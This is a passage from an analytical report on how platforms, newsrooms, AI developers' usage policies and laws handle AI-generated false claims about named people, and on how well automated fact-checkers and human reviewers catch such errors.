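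Enforcement is the weak point of Wikipedia's policy on living people, because most edits appear at once and a false claim stays until somebody notices it. In 2005 an anonymous editor linked the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the hoax stayed up for about four months. Wikipedia adopted the policy after that.

### Newsrooms: what the AI is used for

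News organisations check material before publication. The Associated Press's 2023 standards require staff to treat generative AI output as "unvetted source material", so journalists must verify it. The AP also barred staff from using ChatGPT to create publishable content.

The New York Times sets its AI rules by task. Its internal guidance, which Semafor reported in February 2025, encouraged staff to use approved tools to suggest headlines, summarise articles and think of interview questions, but did not let them use AI to draft or significantly revise an article. Sorting by task is a sensible guide to the likelihood of error, because a model summarising a finished article is given the facts. It is a less reliable guide to harm, because even a short headline can defame someone as badly as the article beneath it. The Times relies on editors to catch bad headlines, as it did before AI.

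These policies work partly because a newsroom publishes a limited number of articles and employs people to read them. A platform can't call the subject of every post, but it could still adopt the distinction between material a journalist has verified and material nobody has.

### One accusation under every rule

Suppose an AI-written post claims that a named local doctor prescribes a dangerous weight-loss drug. The drug is dangerous, but the doctor has never prescribed it. The table shows what would happen under each rule if somebody published the claim where that rule applies.

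| Rule | What happens to the claim | What the rule demands |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2024 | Nothing if a person reads out the script. Realistic AI footage of the doctor gets a prominent label because the subject is health. | A label |
| YouTube, 2026 | Nothing for the script. Realistic AI footage gets the standard label. | A label |
| Google's search raters | A rater who happens to see the page probably applies the stricter standard for health. | Review of a sample |
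| Meta's high-risk labels | Nothing, because the labels don't cover text. A fake video would probably not qualify either, since one local doctor is rarely a matter of public importance. | Review, then a label |
| Wikipedia | Editors must delete the claim unless a reliable source reports that this doctor prescribes the drug. | Evidence |
| Associated Press | A journalist must verify the claim before publishing it. | Evidence and review |

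Only the last two rules direct a reviewer to the false part of the claim. A topic-based rule identifies the subject correctly here but can still miss the error. A medical reviewer checks whether the drug is dangerous, finds that it is, and passes the post. Calling the clinic or searching for a disciplinary finding would protect the doctor, and neither requires medical knowledge.

If the post instead says that the doctor steals from patients' handbags, a topic-based rule may give it no special treatment because it isn't about health, elections or finance. The doctor could still lose just as many patients. A system that checked only accusations could make the opposite mistake. If the doctor does prescribe the drug but the drug is safe, the system might confirm the prescription and overlook the false medical claim. The doctor would still suffer, and patients who believed the post might stop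 taking a medicine they need.

Sorting by subject also wastes effort. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are about sensitive subjects and 100 accuse a named person of something serious. Suppose 30 of those accusations are among the sensitive posts. Reviewing every sensitive post at $5 each costs $10,000 and finds 30 accusations. If software instead looks for accusations directly, detecting 90% of them and wrongly flagging 3% of the other posts, reviewers read 90 accusations and 297 harmless posts, which costs $1,935. The figures are invented, but accusations against named people are probably much rarer than posts about health or news, so a platform that targets them can spend more on checking each post.

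Software will still misclassify some accusations. "Ask him why he left his last hospital" accuses a doctor without naming an offence, and neighbours may recognise someone from a local nickname that software misses. Satire, court reports and quotations from a victim may contain the same words as a libel. As with citation lookups, a flag should therefore lead to a check rather than automatic removal.

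It would be better to sort by claim, as VetScore does, and to let one post fall into several tiers. If a post made claims about a doctor and a drug, the claim about the doctor would then need a source about the doctor, and the claim about the drug would need a medical source. Wikipedia's two standards already work this way, though its volunteers apply them by hand.

### When some content carries a mark

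Labels may also change how people see posts without them. If a platform puts a warning on some false stories, readers may assume it has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the "implied truth effect" and tested it in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some saw no warnings, while others saw some of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines, but people who saw them rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The table gives the proportion of false headlines they said they would consider sharing.

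| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" marks on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warnings alone reduce sharing of each marked false headline by 13.7 percentage points and increase sharing of each unmarked one by 6.4. If both effects stayed the same size, a platform would have to mark about 32% of its false stories (6.4 / 20.1) before the warnings reduced the total sharing of false stories, and few platforms mark anywhere near that share.

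Warnings would probably do less to make unmarked stories seem true if they were rare. Pennycook and colleagues show that it can be rational to trust unmarked stories more, but the same reasoning limits how much more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 stories are false. If fact-checkers mark 100 of them, the other 900 contain 100 false ones, so the chance that an unmarked story is false falls from 20% to 11%. If they mark only 10, it falls to 19.2%, and a reader who knows how little the fact-checkers cover should hardly feel reassured. The danger is greatest when readers overestimate how much a platform checks. A "High Risk" label may encourage that mistake, since people could reasonably suppose that Meta looks for high-risk posts everywhere.

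Other research is more reassuring about warnings. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found no consistent evidence that warnings on some headlines changed belief in the others. Martel and Rand (2024) combined experiments with over 14,000 participants and found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced the sharing of false headlines by about a quarter and worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Platforms therefore have reason to design warnings carefully because of the implied truth effect, but only a weak reason to abandon them.

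All these studies concern warnings that a story is false or disputed. AI labels describe only how content was made, and the evidence for them is less encouraging. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to trust it or want to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling it false. Many participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision, so the label could penalise a newsroom that had checked its work.

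In another experiment, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that the author was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, so this result may not apply to accusations, which they have to take on trust.

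The closest test of an implied truth effect for AI labels is *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues. They asked more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU to judge claims that came with pictures. Labels made claims with AI images less credible, whether the claims were true or false. False claims with real photographs became more credible when other images had labels. An invented accusation against the doctor could gain credibility in the same way if it appeared under an old photograph of the doctor.

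Pennycook and colleagues propose marking verified content too, which removed the effect in their second experiment. To reproduce this remedy, a platform would have to mark claims that somebody had checked against evidence. The industry standard that Meta and YouTube both support for attaching information about a file's origin would not do this. It could help show that a photograph came from a camera, but it does not verify the caption.

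Platforms could also state the limits of the check in the label itself, for example "Made with AI. Nobody has checked whether this is true." That would stop people from reading an AI label as a fact-check, but it can't help with posts that have no label. For serious accusations against named people, a platform could stop recommending the post until someone supplies a source. This protects the doctor more than a label does, because fewer patients see the claim in the meantime. It would also hold back true accusations, including those from patients who have no newspaper report to cite, so the platform would need reviewers who could accept other evidence and decide quickly.

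## Rules that require a qualified person to review AI output

Some developers and legislators require a person to review certain AI output before it reaches anyone, or let businesses skip a disclosure if they arrange a review. Most of these rules protect people who receive advice or are the subject of a decision. They do little for someone like Ashley MacIsaac, who was only described in the output.

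### Anthropic's high-risk areas

Anthropic has an unusually detailed policy. It binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's Claude models, including businesses that build products on them. The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November and lists 11 high-risk areas:

- Legal: advising someone on their rights or liability, or on what to do in a specific matter, or preparing documents for them to sign or file
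- Medical: diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment, or interpreting someone's symptoms or test results
- Finance: recommending specific investments to someone, advising on their taxes or preparing their tax return
- Credit: approving or refusing a loan, setting its terms or scoring creditworthiness
- Insurance: pricing a policy, or deciding a claim or what is covered
- Housing: ranking or rejecting applicants, or starting an eviction or foreclosure
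- Employment: hiring, setting pay or shifts, evaluating or dismissing workers
- Education and credentials: deciding admissions, professional licences or misconduct cases, or grading important exams
- Healthcare access: setting priority on a waiting list or deciding who is eligible for treatment
- Public benefits and services: deciding who gets them and how much
- Legal status and adjudication: deciding civil disputes, immigration or asylum

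A recommendation has to concern a particular person. An explanation of how a blood-pressure drug works is general information, which the policy exempts, but telling a patient to halve the dose is a recommendation. Anthropic also exempts wellness content, internal drafts, and help with understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made.

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. A diagnosis would normally go to a doctor, while an experienced recruiter could review a shortlist of job applicants. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. The business must also clearly tell whoever receives the advice, or is the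 subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it, but does not have to name Claude.

Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully". The policy sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many outputs one person can approve, and it doesn't require the reviewer to consult a source or keep a record. A doctor who approves a draft after five seconds has probably broken the rule, but the policy has no measure that would prove it.

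One exception works like a harm tier. Where the law permits, a business can pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered or grant a public benefit without human review, because a mistake in favour of the person affected is unlikely to hurt them. A partial payment or a conditional approval still needs human review.

The rule also has a large gap. It applies to people who use Claude to provide a recommendation, so on the most natural reading, no doctor has to review the answer when someone asks about their own rash. The same rule at OpenAI would probably not have helped Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who nearly died of an embolism, because he was asking ChatGPT about himself.

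### How the list changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required review only when a business gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. It banned automated decisions about individuals' credit, jobs and housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) moved those decisions to a longer list of high-risk uses, so businesses could use Claude for them if a qualified professional reviewed the result.

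The 2024 list also included journalism, meaning automatically generating content and publishing it "for external consumption". According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), this category stayed on the list until November 2026.

Third parties may have lost less protection than it seems. Rijo describes the old category as requiring human review and disclosure, but the 2024 text required review only for "advice, recommendations, or subjective decisions" and encouraged it for other content. A publisher could have argued that a news report wrongly calling a man a sex offender was none of these three. The category also fit the risk of harm poorly, because it covered automated football results but not an accusation written by Claude that someone copied and posted by hand.

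Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy drops that limit. If a lender's staff saw the model's recommendation and the customer saw only a rejection letter, the lender might have argued in 2025 that the output was internal. The current policy protects that customer as the subject of the decision.

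Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties for high-risk recommendations are unchanged. Those duties are still review and disclosure, but Anthropic changed who has to fulfil them by removing journalism and the consumer-facing limit.

### OpenAI and Google

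In October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage Policies* barred "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The rule applied to everyone who used OpenAI's services. The same version banned automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, according to *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

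OpenAI's earlier rule required businesses and developers building on its models to have a qualified professional review tailored legal, medical and financial advice, and to disclose that AI had helped. The October 2025 wording applied to more people but required less, since a professional's "appropriate involvement" could stop short of reading the answer. Its scope also depended on licensing law. Most American states don't license people who prepare tax returns, so OpenAI's clause might not have covered some tax advice that would need review under Anthropic's policy.

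According to some news reports, the new wording meant that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, denied this on X and wrote that the model's behaviour had not changed. The law firm Baker Donelson also told clients, in its alert *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, that they could still ask for such advice.

OpenAI revised its policies again on 20 November 2026. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" among the changes.

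The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is narrower than Anthropic's. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that could materially damage someone's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, but has no general requirement for a professional to review advice. In 2025, Google's terms for Gemini developers were stricter about medicine and barred developers from using the service to give medical advice.

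### Laws that accept review instead of disclosure

Anthropic requires review and disclosure together. In the EU and California, legislators have instead let a review replace the disclosure.

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a deployer that publishes text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. The deployer is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption does not apply to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so deployers must disclose these even if an editor has approved them.

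Altay and Gilardi found that readers trust a headline less when it has an AI label, so the exemption gives publishers a reason to review their articles. But the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor who fixed the grammar of a false accusation might claim the exemption without checking any facts. Editorial responsibility may help the accused person more than the review does, because it identifies someone who has to answer for the article.

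California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills.

A clinic can therefore use a disclaimer instead of a review, which is cheaper. If a nurse earning $60 an hour takes three minutes to review a message, the review costs $3, while a standard disclaimer costs almost nothing. AB 3030 doesn't prevent the clinic from then sending an unchecked message with a wrong dose. General warnings have done little to change how much people rely on AI, so the disclaimer's contact details are probably more useful than its warning, at least for patients who already have doubts.

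Utah requires disclosure and has no exemption for AI output that a person has reviewed. Under its 2024 law, as amended in 2025, people in licensed occupations must prominently disclose that a client is dealing with generative AI when the interaction is high-risk. High-risk interactions include collecting sensitive data, such as health records, and giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. Other businesses generally have to disclose only when a customer clearly asks. A business also cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection charge by blaming the AI for a false statement, and this rule may improve accuracy more than disclosure does.

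Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Nevada also restricts using AI to provide mental healthcare.

### People whom the output describes

Suppose a landlord asks Claude to screen a prospective tenant, and Claude wrongly reports an eviction. The applicant never used Claude, but a qualified person must review the recommendation because the landlord is deciding whether to rent to them. If a local website publishes the same false claim in an article, Anthropic doesn't require anyone to review it, even though any landlord in town could read it.

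The table applies each rule to a more serious case, in which a news site uses AI to write an article that falsely calls a named man a sex offender.

| Rule | What it requires in general | What it requires for the article |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Review and disclosure for high-risk recommendations | No review, though a separate rule bans misleading information about a person |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A licensed professional's involvement in some advice, and human review of high-stakes decisions | No review, though a separate rule bans defamation |
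| Google, December 2024 | Human supervision of some automated decisions | No review, because publishing an article isn't such a decision |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Disclosure, or review with editorial responsibility | One or the other, if the subject is a matter of public interest |
| California, AB 3030 | A disclaimer, or review by a licensed provider | Nothing |
| Utah | Disclosure in high-risk interactions | Nothing |
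| Illinois, therapy law | Professional review of AI-generated treatment plans | Nothing |

The developers' bans are useful against someone who sets out to smear the man, but they don't help much when the publisher believes the claim. Anthropic forbids users to "create or disseminate deceptive or misleading information" about a person. Read literally, this could cover an innocent mistake, but the publisher doesn't know they are making one, and no rule requires them to check.

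These rules can leave even patients unprotected. If an AI-written referral letter to a specialist wrongly states that a patient abuses painkillers, the patient may get worse treatment for years. AB 3030 doesn't apply because the letter goes to another doctor. Anthropic's rule might not apply either if the letter only summarises the patient's history and doesn't recommend a treatment.

A reasonable explanation for this pattern is that professional licensing and consumer protection both assume a relationship with a client, and defamation law already exists for everyone else. But in the United States, defamation law gives public figures almost no protection against the first publication of a fabricated claim, and a private person usually has to discover the claim and sue.

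Anthropic could close part of the gap by adding a twelfth area for publishing a serious accusation against an identifiable person. The reviewer would have to confirm that a reliable source supports the claim and concerns the right person, but wouldn't need a licence. Newsrooms that already edit their articles would have little extra work, and automated football results would stay exempt.

Such a rule would suit articles better than live answers, which a search engine would have to check automatically or withhold. It might also discourage small organisations from publishing true accusations, but a careful publisher should do this work anyway.

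### Who would notice a skipped review

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how people use Claude. The company can warn customers, restrict their access or cut them off. Until November 2026, the policy let Anthropic penalize customers if it learned of a violation, but now, as Rijo points out, the company only has to suspect one. This makes it easier to act against a customer who seems to be skipping reviews, but also easier to punish an innocent one.

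A developer can see what its model wrote but usually not what happened next, so violations of these rules are hard to detect. Anthropic can't tell from a message drafted for a patient whether a doctor then spends ten minutes on it or none. Violations are even harder to detect when a business allows its software to send recommendations automatically from its own servers.

Suppose a business sends 10,000 recommendations a month and each review costs $5. Skipping the reviews saves $50,000 a month. If losing access to the model would cost the business $1 million, the risk of losing it deters the business from skipping reviews only when the chance of being caught exceeds 5% a month. That calculation leaves out lawsuits and professional discipline, which may well matter more to a hospital than its contract with Anthropic.

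There appear to be no published figures on how many customers Anthropic or OpenAI has penalised for skipping a required review. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without a baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Those referrals concern possible crimes, so the figure provides no information about unreviewed medical advice.

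Public authorities have stronger powers. National regulators in the EU can fine a deployer that breaches Article 50 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In California, medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break AB 3030, and the state's licensing system covers hospitals and clinics. Utah's consumer-protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. No penalty under any of these three disclosure rules seems to have been widely reported, which could mean either that businesses comply or that nobody checks.

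In 2024 the Texas attorney general used ordinary consumer-protection law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its advertising claims about how rarely its software made errors. The company, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, denied wrongdoing. The state could compare those claims with evidence of the software's accuracy, which is much easier than finding out whether a doctor read a particular message.

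### Do these terms just shift liability?

Bloomberg Government describes OpenAI's clause on professional advice as one way developers can protect themselves by shifting liability to users. Baker Donelson reads the October 2025 changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and FindLaw, a legal information site, thinks they reflect OpenAI's need for stronger legal protection. OpenAI's statement lends this view some support, because a clause that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged doesn't make its answers safer for someone who never reads the terms.

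The reply is that responsibility should go to whoever can check the output. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot isn't their doctor or lawyer. The reply is convincing for a hospital, which has the patient's records and employs people who can interpret them, while the developer has seen only what somebody typed into the model. It therefore makes sense to require the hospital to review a diagnosis, though its reviewers may still miss errors.

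The reply fails for someone at home who asks about a tender groin or a disability settlement. They have no licensed colleague to involve, and often they ask the chatbot because they can't afford a professional. OpenAI also markets a health service to these people. If a clause requires a professional's involvement, the company can cite it in court, but these users have no practical way to comply.

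The charge of shifting liability is partly wrong for third parties. A man whom ChatGPT defames never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the terms can't take away his right to sue the company. The terms could still weaken his case indirectly, as OpenAI's warnings weakened Mark Walters's case in Georgia.

The terms may also help an injured person by making a careless deployer easier to blame. Cornelißen warns product teams that customers can hold them to whatever the policy now states explicitly. A patient suing a clinic could likewise point out that the clinic had agreed to have a qualified person review each diagnosis but failed to. The breach would make it harder for the clinic to claim that nobody expected a review, though it wouldn't settle the case.

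A developer that wanted its terms to do more than allocate blame could check whether customers comply with them. It could require high-risk customers to record who approved each recommendation, how long they spent on it and what they changed, and then audit a sample. Keeping these records would cost money. Because they would contain sensitive information, the customer should hold them and remove patients' names before an audit. The records would expose the worst cases fairly quickly. If 1% of a model's drafts contain a serious error, a clinic that approves 10,000 drafts should be correcting about 100, and a clinic that approves that many without changing any is probably not reading them.

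## How automated checks and human reviewers perform

A duty to review AI output protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors. Software and human reviewers each miss many errors, so a strict tier will often need both. Software costs much less and usually runs first.

### The automated pipeline

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure for checking a long answer. A language model splits each sentence into separate claims. A search tool looks for evidence about each claim, for example on Wikipedia, and another model labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". The deployer can then release the claim, correct it or escalate it to a person.

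Suppose an answer states that a plumber closed his firm in 2019 after a fraud conviction. The system should check that he had a firm, that it closed in 2019, that he has a fraud conviction, and that the conviction came before the closure.

Splitting also introduces errors. Kartáč and colleagues checked 120 pieces produced by VetScore's splitting by hand and found faults in 11. Most were minor, but five slightly changed a claim's meaning and two left it unclear what a word such as "it" referred to. In an answer about two men with the same name, an unclear "he" could attach a conviction to the wrong man. *ElementCheck* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by splitting complicated sentences more finely than simple ones.

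A checker can miss an error even when a text is split perfectly into separate claims. Bing's summary combined two men named Battle, an educator and a terrorist, and much of it was true of one or the other. A checker that takes each claim separately could find sources for the claims about each man and pass the whole summary.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) found that large improvements in retrieving evidence brought smaller improvements in judging numerical claims, probably because models have trouble interpreting numbers in context.

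### When there is no evidence to retrieve

If nobody has written about the plumber, the search returns nothing, whether his conviction is real or invented. Models also fabricate most about obscure subjects like him. *PhantomBench* (2026) points out that most tests of factual accuracy need a known right answer, which is often unavailable for rare subjects. Published detection rates therefore probably overstate how well automated checks protect private individuals.

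A checker also needs a rule for missing evidence. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tells graders not to count a claim as a hallucination just because the reference answer doesn't mention it. That is fair in a test, where a model shouldn't lose points for adding a correct detail. But if the same rule decided which claims to release, it would let through accusations against people who have no record online.

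The fact-checking prompt in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) adds a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", for claims that the model can't confirm or refute. The deployer can then handle these claims according to their harm tier. For example, it might release a plumber's opening hours marked as unconfirmed, but withhold a claim that he was convicted of a crime, or have a person check it with the court. This protects him from an invented conviction, though it also hides some real ones.

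Retrieval can also find a real conviction that belongs to someone else, as seems to have happened to MacIsaac, so the source for an accusation should match the accused person on some detail besides the name. A checker that corrects a claim should also check the correction, because the model writing it can fabricate too.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Some methods avoid the search and look for signs of guessing. They ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

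entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If a model names Leeds as someone's birthplace in five answers out of ten, York in three and Hull in two, the entropy is 1.03. If it answers York all ten times, the entropy is zero and the method treats York as reliable, even if the person was born in Hull.

Such consistent mistakes are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B, a small older model, gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten in about 12% of its hallucinations. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, but consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase. All four types of detector in that study performed poorly on consistent errors.

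Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the test in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.595, and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, another agreement method, scored 0.579. BEACON, which combines 31 signals, scored 0.825 in its best run. But agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.91 on three diagnoses in a study described below, so deployers would have to test it on their own kind of content.

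Generating repeated answers also takes considerable time and money, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that it doesn't readily guarantee any particular error rate. Asking a different model may be a better use of the money, because *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors a model makes consistently often differ from one model to another. But two models that learned from the same false article can still agree on the false claim.

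### Checking against guidelines and rules

Professional guidelines give a checker a firmer basis than the model's own judgment. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a verifier for AI agents that diagnose patients. An agent requests examinations one at a time and then names a disease. GLEAN retrieves clinical guidelines for that disease, and a language model rates how well each of the agent's steps fits them. GLEAN then adds up the ratings, giving later steps more weight, and converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. If the uncertainty is too high, it consults another guideline and checks whether the steps fit a competing disease better.

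The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with three abdominal diseases. With the larger of two models, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for agreement between repeated answers. In a simpler version on the smaller model, replacing the guideline with an empty placeholder cut the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.63, so performance depended heavily on the guideline's content.

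About half of the diagnoses in the test were wrong. Among the half that GLEAN scored highest, 10.8% were still wrong, which is too many for a hospital to act on them without human review. Three clinicians rated its usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but that doesn't show that they caught more errors with it. The approach also needs a guideline to check against, and no guideline can establish whether a particular man has a criminal record.

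Fixed rules suit dates, numbers and identifiers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the model writes a draft, logical rules check that the expert has supplied the required information. For instance, if the notes contain a safety-critical word, they must also give the type of failure and a risk class. The system then compares the draft with the source material, using exact matching for details such as serial numbers and similarity of meaning for whole statements. The table shows the results of 100 test runs per component.

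| Content checked after writing | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Unlike most fact-checkers, HAIMEDA can check for omissions, because it has source material that shows what the draft should contain. However, it inherits any mistake in that material. The rules that run before writing take less than 20 milliseconds. Checking statements takes 16.6 seconds per chapter, which is fast enough for an expert report but too slow for a search summary.

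### Keeping errors under a chosen limit

A deployer who uses a risk score still has to choose a cut-off. Conformal methods set it using examples that someone has already checked, so that errors should stay under a chosen limit. For long answers, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes splitting the text into claims and removing those whose uncertainty is above the cut-off.

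Stricter limits need more checked examples. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the classic formula for the cut-off. With n checked examples and a limit of α, the cut-off is the score ranked (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. With 50 examples, a 5% limit uses the 49th score, but a 1% limit would need a 51st, so 50 examples are too few.

In a related method, a deployer ranks claims it has already checked by the model's confidence and releases them, starting with the most confident, until the error rate gets too high. In this invented example, the deployer has checked 1,000 claims and found 100 false. The last column allows for chance by giving the highest true error rate that is plausible at 95% confidence.

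| Claims released | False claims among them | Error rate in the data | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Based on the data alone, a tier with a 5% limit can release 850 of 1,000 claims, while a tier with a 1% limit can release 500. The stricter limit withholds 35 more false claims, but also 315 more true ones.

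Allowing for chance makes the difference between the tiers much larger. The deployer can release 700 claims in the 5% tier and withhold the other 30%, but has to withhold every claim in the 1% tier, because two errors in 300 claims could easily come from a true error rate of 2%. If the deployer checked 10,000 claims and found the same proportions, the top 3,000 would contain 20 errors and the highest plausible error rate would fall to 0.97%. The deployer could then release 30% of the claims in the 1% tier.

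Consistent mistakes can make a strict error limit impossible to meet. If 2% of claims are false even at the model's highest confidence, no confidence cut-off will meet a 1% limit, however many examples the deployer checks.

Khosravi and Huo tested a more advanced method that updates its cut-off as answers come in. It released 52.7% of answers on average across eight tests and stayed within the error limit in all 480 runs. Six of the eight headline results used a limit of 20% or 25%, and only school maths problems had a 5% limit. On medical exam questions with a 20% limit, the method released 39.4% of answers, of which 11.4% were wrong. The models were small enough for an organisation to run itself, so stronger models might well release more.

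The researchers also arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders. The method still never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of 16 such tests it released nothing. A system that withholds everything makes no errors, so *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes also measuring how much useful content remains. The methods that study tested became unreliable when new questions differed from the checked examples. Each tier therefore needs its own checked examples. Claims about little-known people are among the hardest to check.

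### Grading the check and grading the stakes

The term "verification" covers many different procedures. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts them by where the standard of truth comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the text | The output matches the rules |
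| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as a measurement or a known answer | The claims it checked are correct |
| L3 | A formal system that can fully settle one property | Nothing is missing on that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole field | Nothing is missing within that field |
| L5 | A universal checker | Impossible to build |

Open-ended fact-checking, diagnosis and legal analysis can't go above L2, because no formal system contains everything that is true about the world. An L2 check can therefore still miss omissions, such as a failure to advise someone to go to hospital. Agreement between repeated answers counts only as L0. Looking up a legal citation in an official collection can reach L2, but only for the claim that the case exists.

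The scale needs more testing. AI raters that applied it agreed fairly well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no independent human raters have tried it. One of Yin's experiments also shows that a more complicated pipeline can do worse. A language model working alone solved all 20 maths problems in each of three runs. With a system that split up the problems and verified the parts, the scores fell to 16, 15 and 13, largely because of how the model had split the problems.

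*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting language models that evaluate other models' medical output into tiers, according to the stakes of their use. Tier A covers research and teaching. Tier B covers work that affects patients indirectly, such as summarising records for a doctor, and a person must verify the output before clinical use. Tier C covers uses that directly inform care, such as triage and drug safety alerts.

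The requirements increase with the tier. Experts at one site can validate a Tier A judge, but validating a Tier C judge takes several institutions and a replication. For monitoring, Tier A requires recording the model's version, Tier B requires recalibration every quarter, and Tier C requires continuous checks. The framework is a proposal, and Li and colleagues describe its pass marks as starting points that still need validation.

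MedJUDGE was developed after a review of 49 studies, of which 36 used judges from OpenAI's GPT family and 13 involved no human experts. A judge that shares training data with the model it evaluates may share its gaps, so the two can agree often and both be wrong. MedJUDGE therefore calls for judges from different model families. Yin would still not count another language model as an independent source of truth. Both positions have some support. Models often differ in their consistent errors, but in the NOHARM study, a reviewer model from another company did only slightly better than a model reviewing its own output.

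The two schemes would work well together because MedJUDGE's tiers don't specify what a verdict must be based on, and Yin's levels don't account for harm. A deployer could require an L2 check for every claim in its top tier and accept L0 or L1 for the rest.

### What human reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At that rate, a $5 review of a claim that is 95% likely to be right pays for itself only if an error would do more than $300 of damage. If the reviewer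 caught 80% of errors, that threshold would fall to $125.

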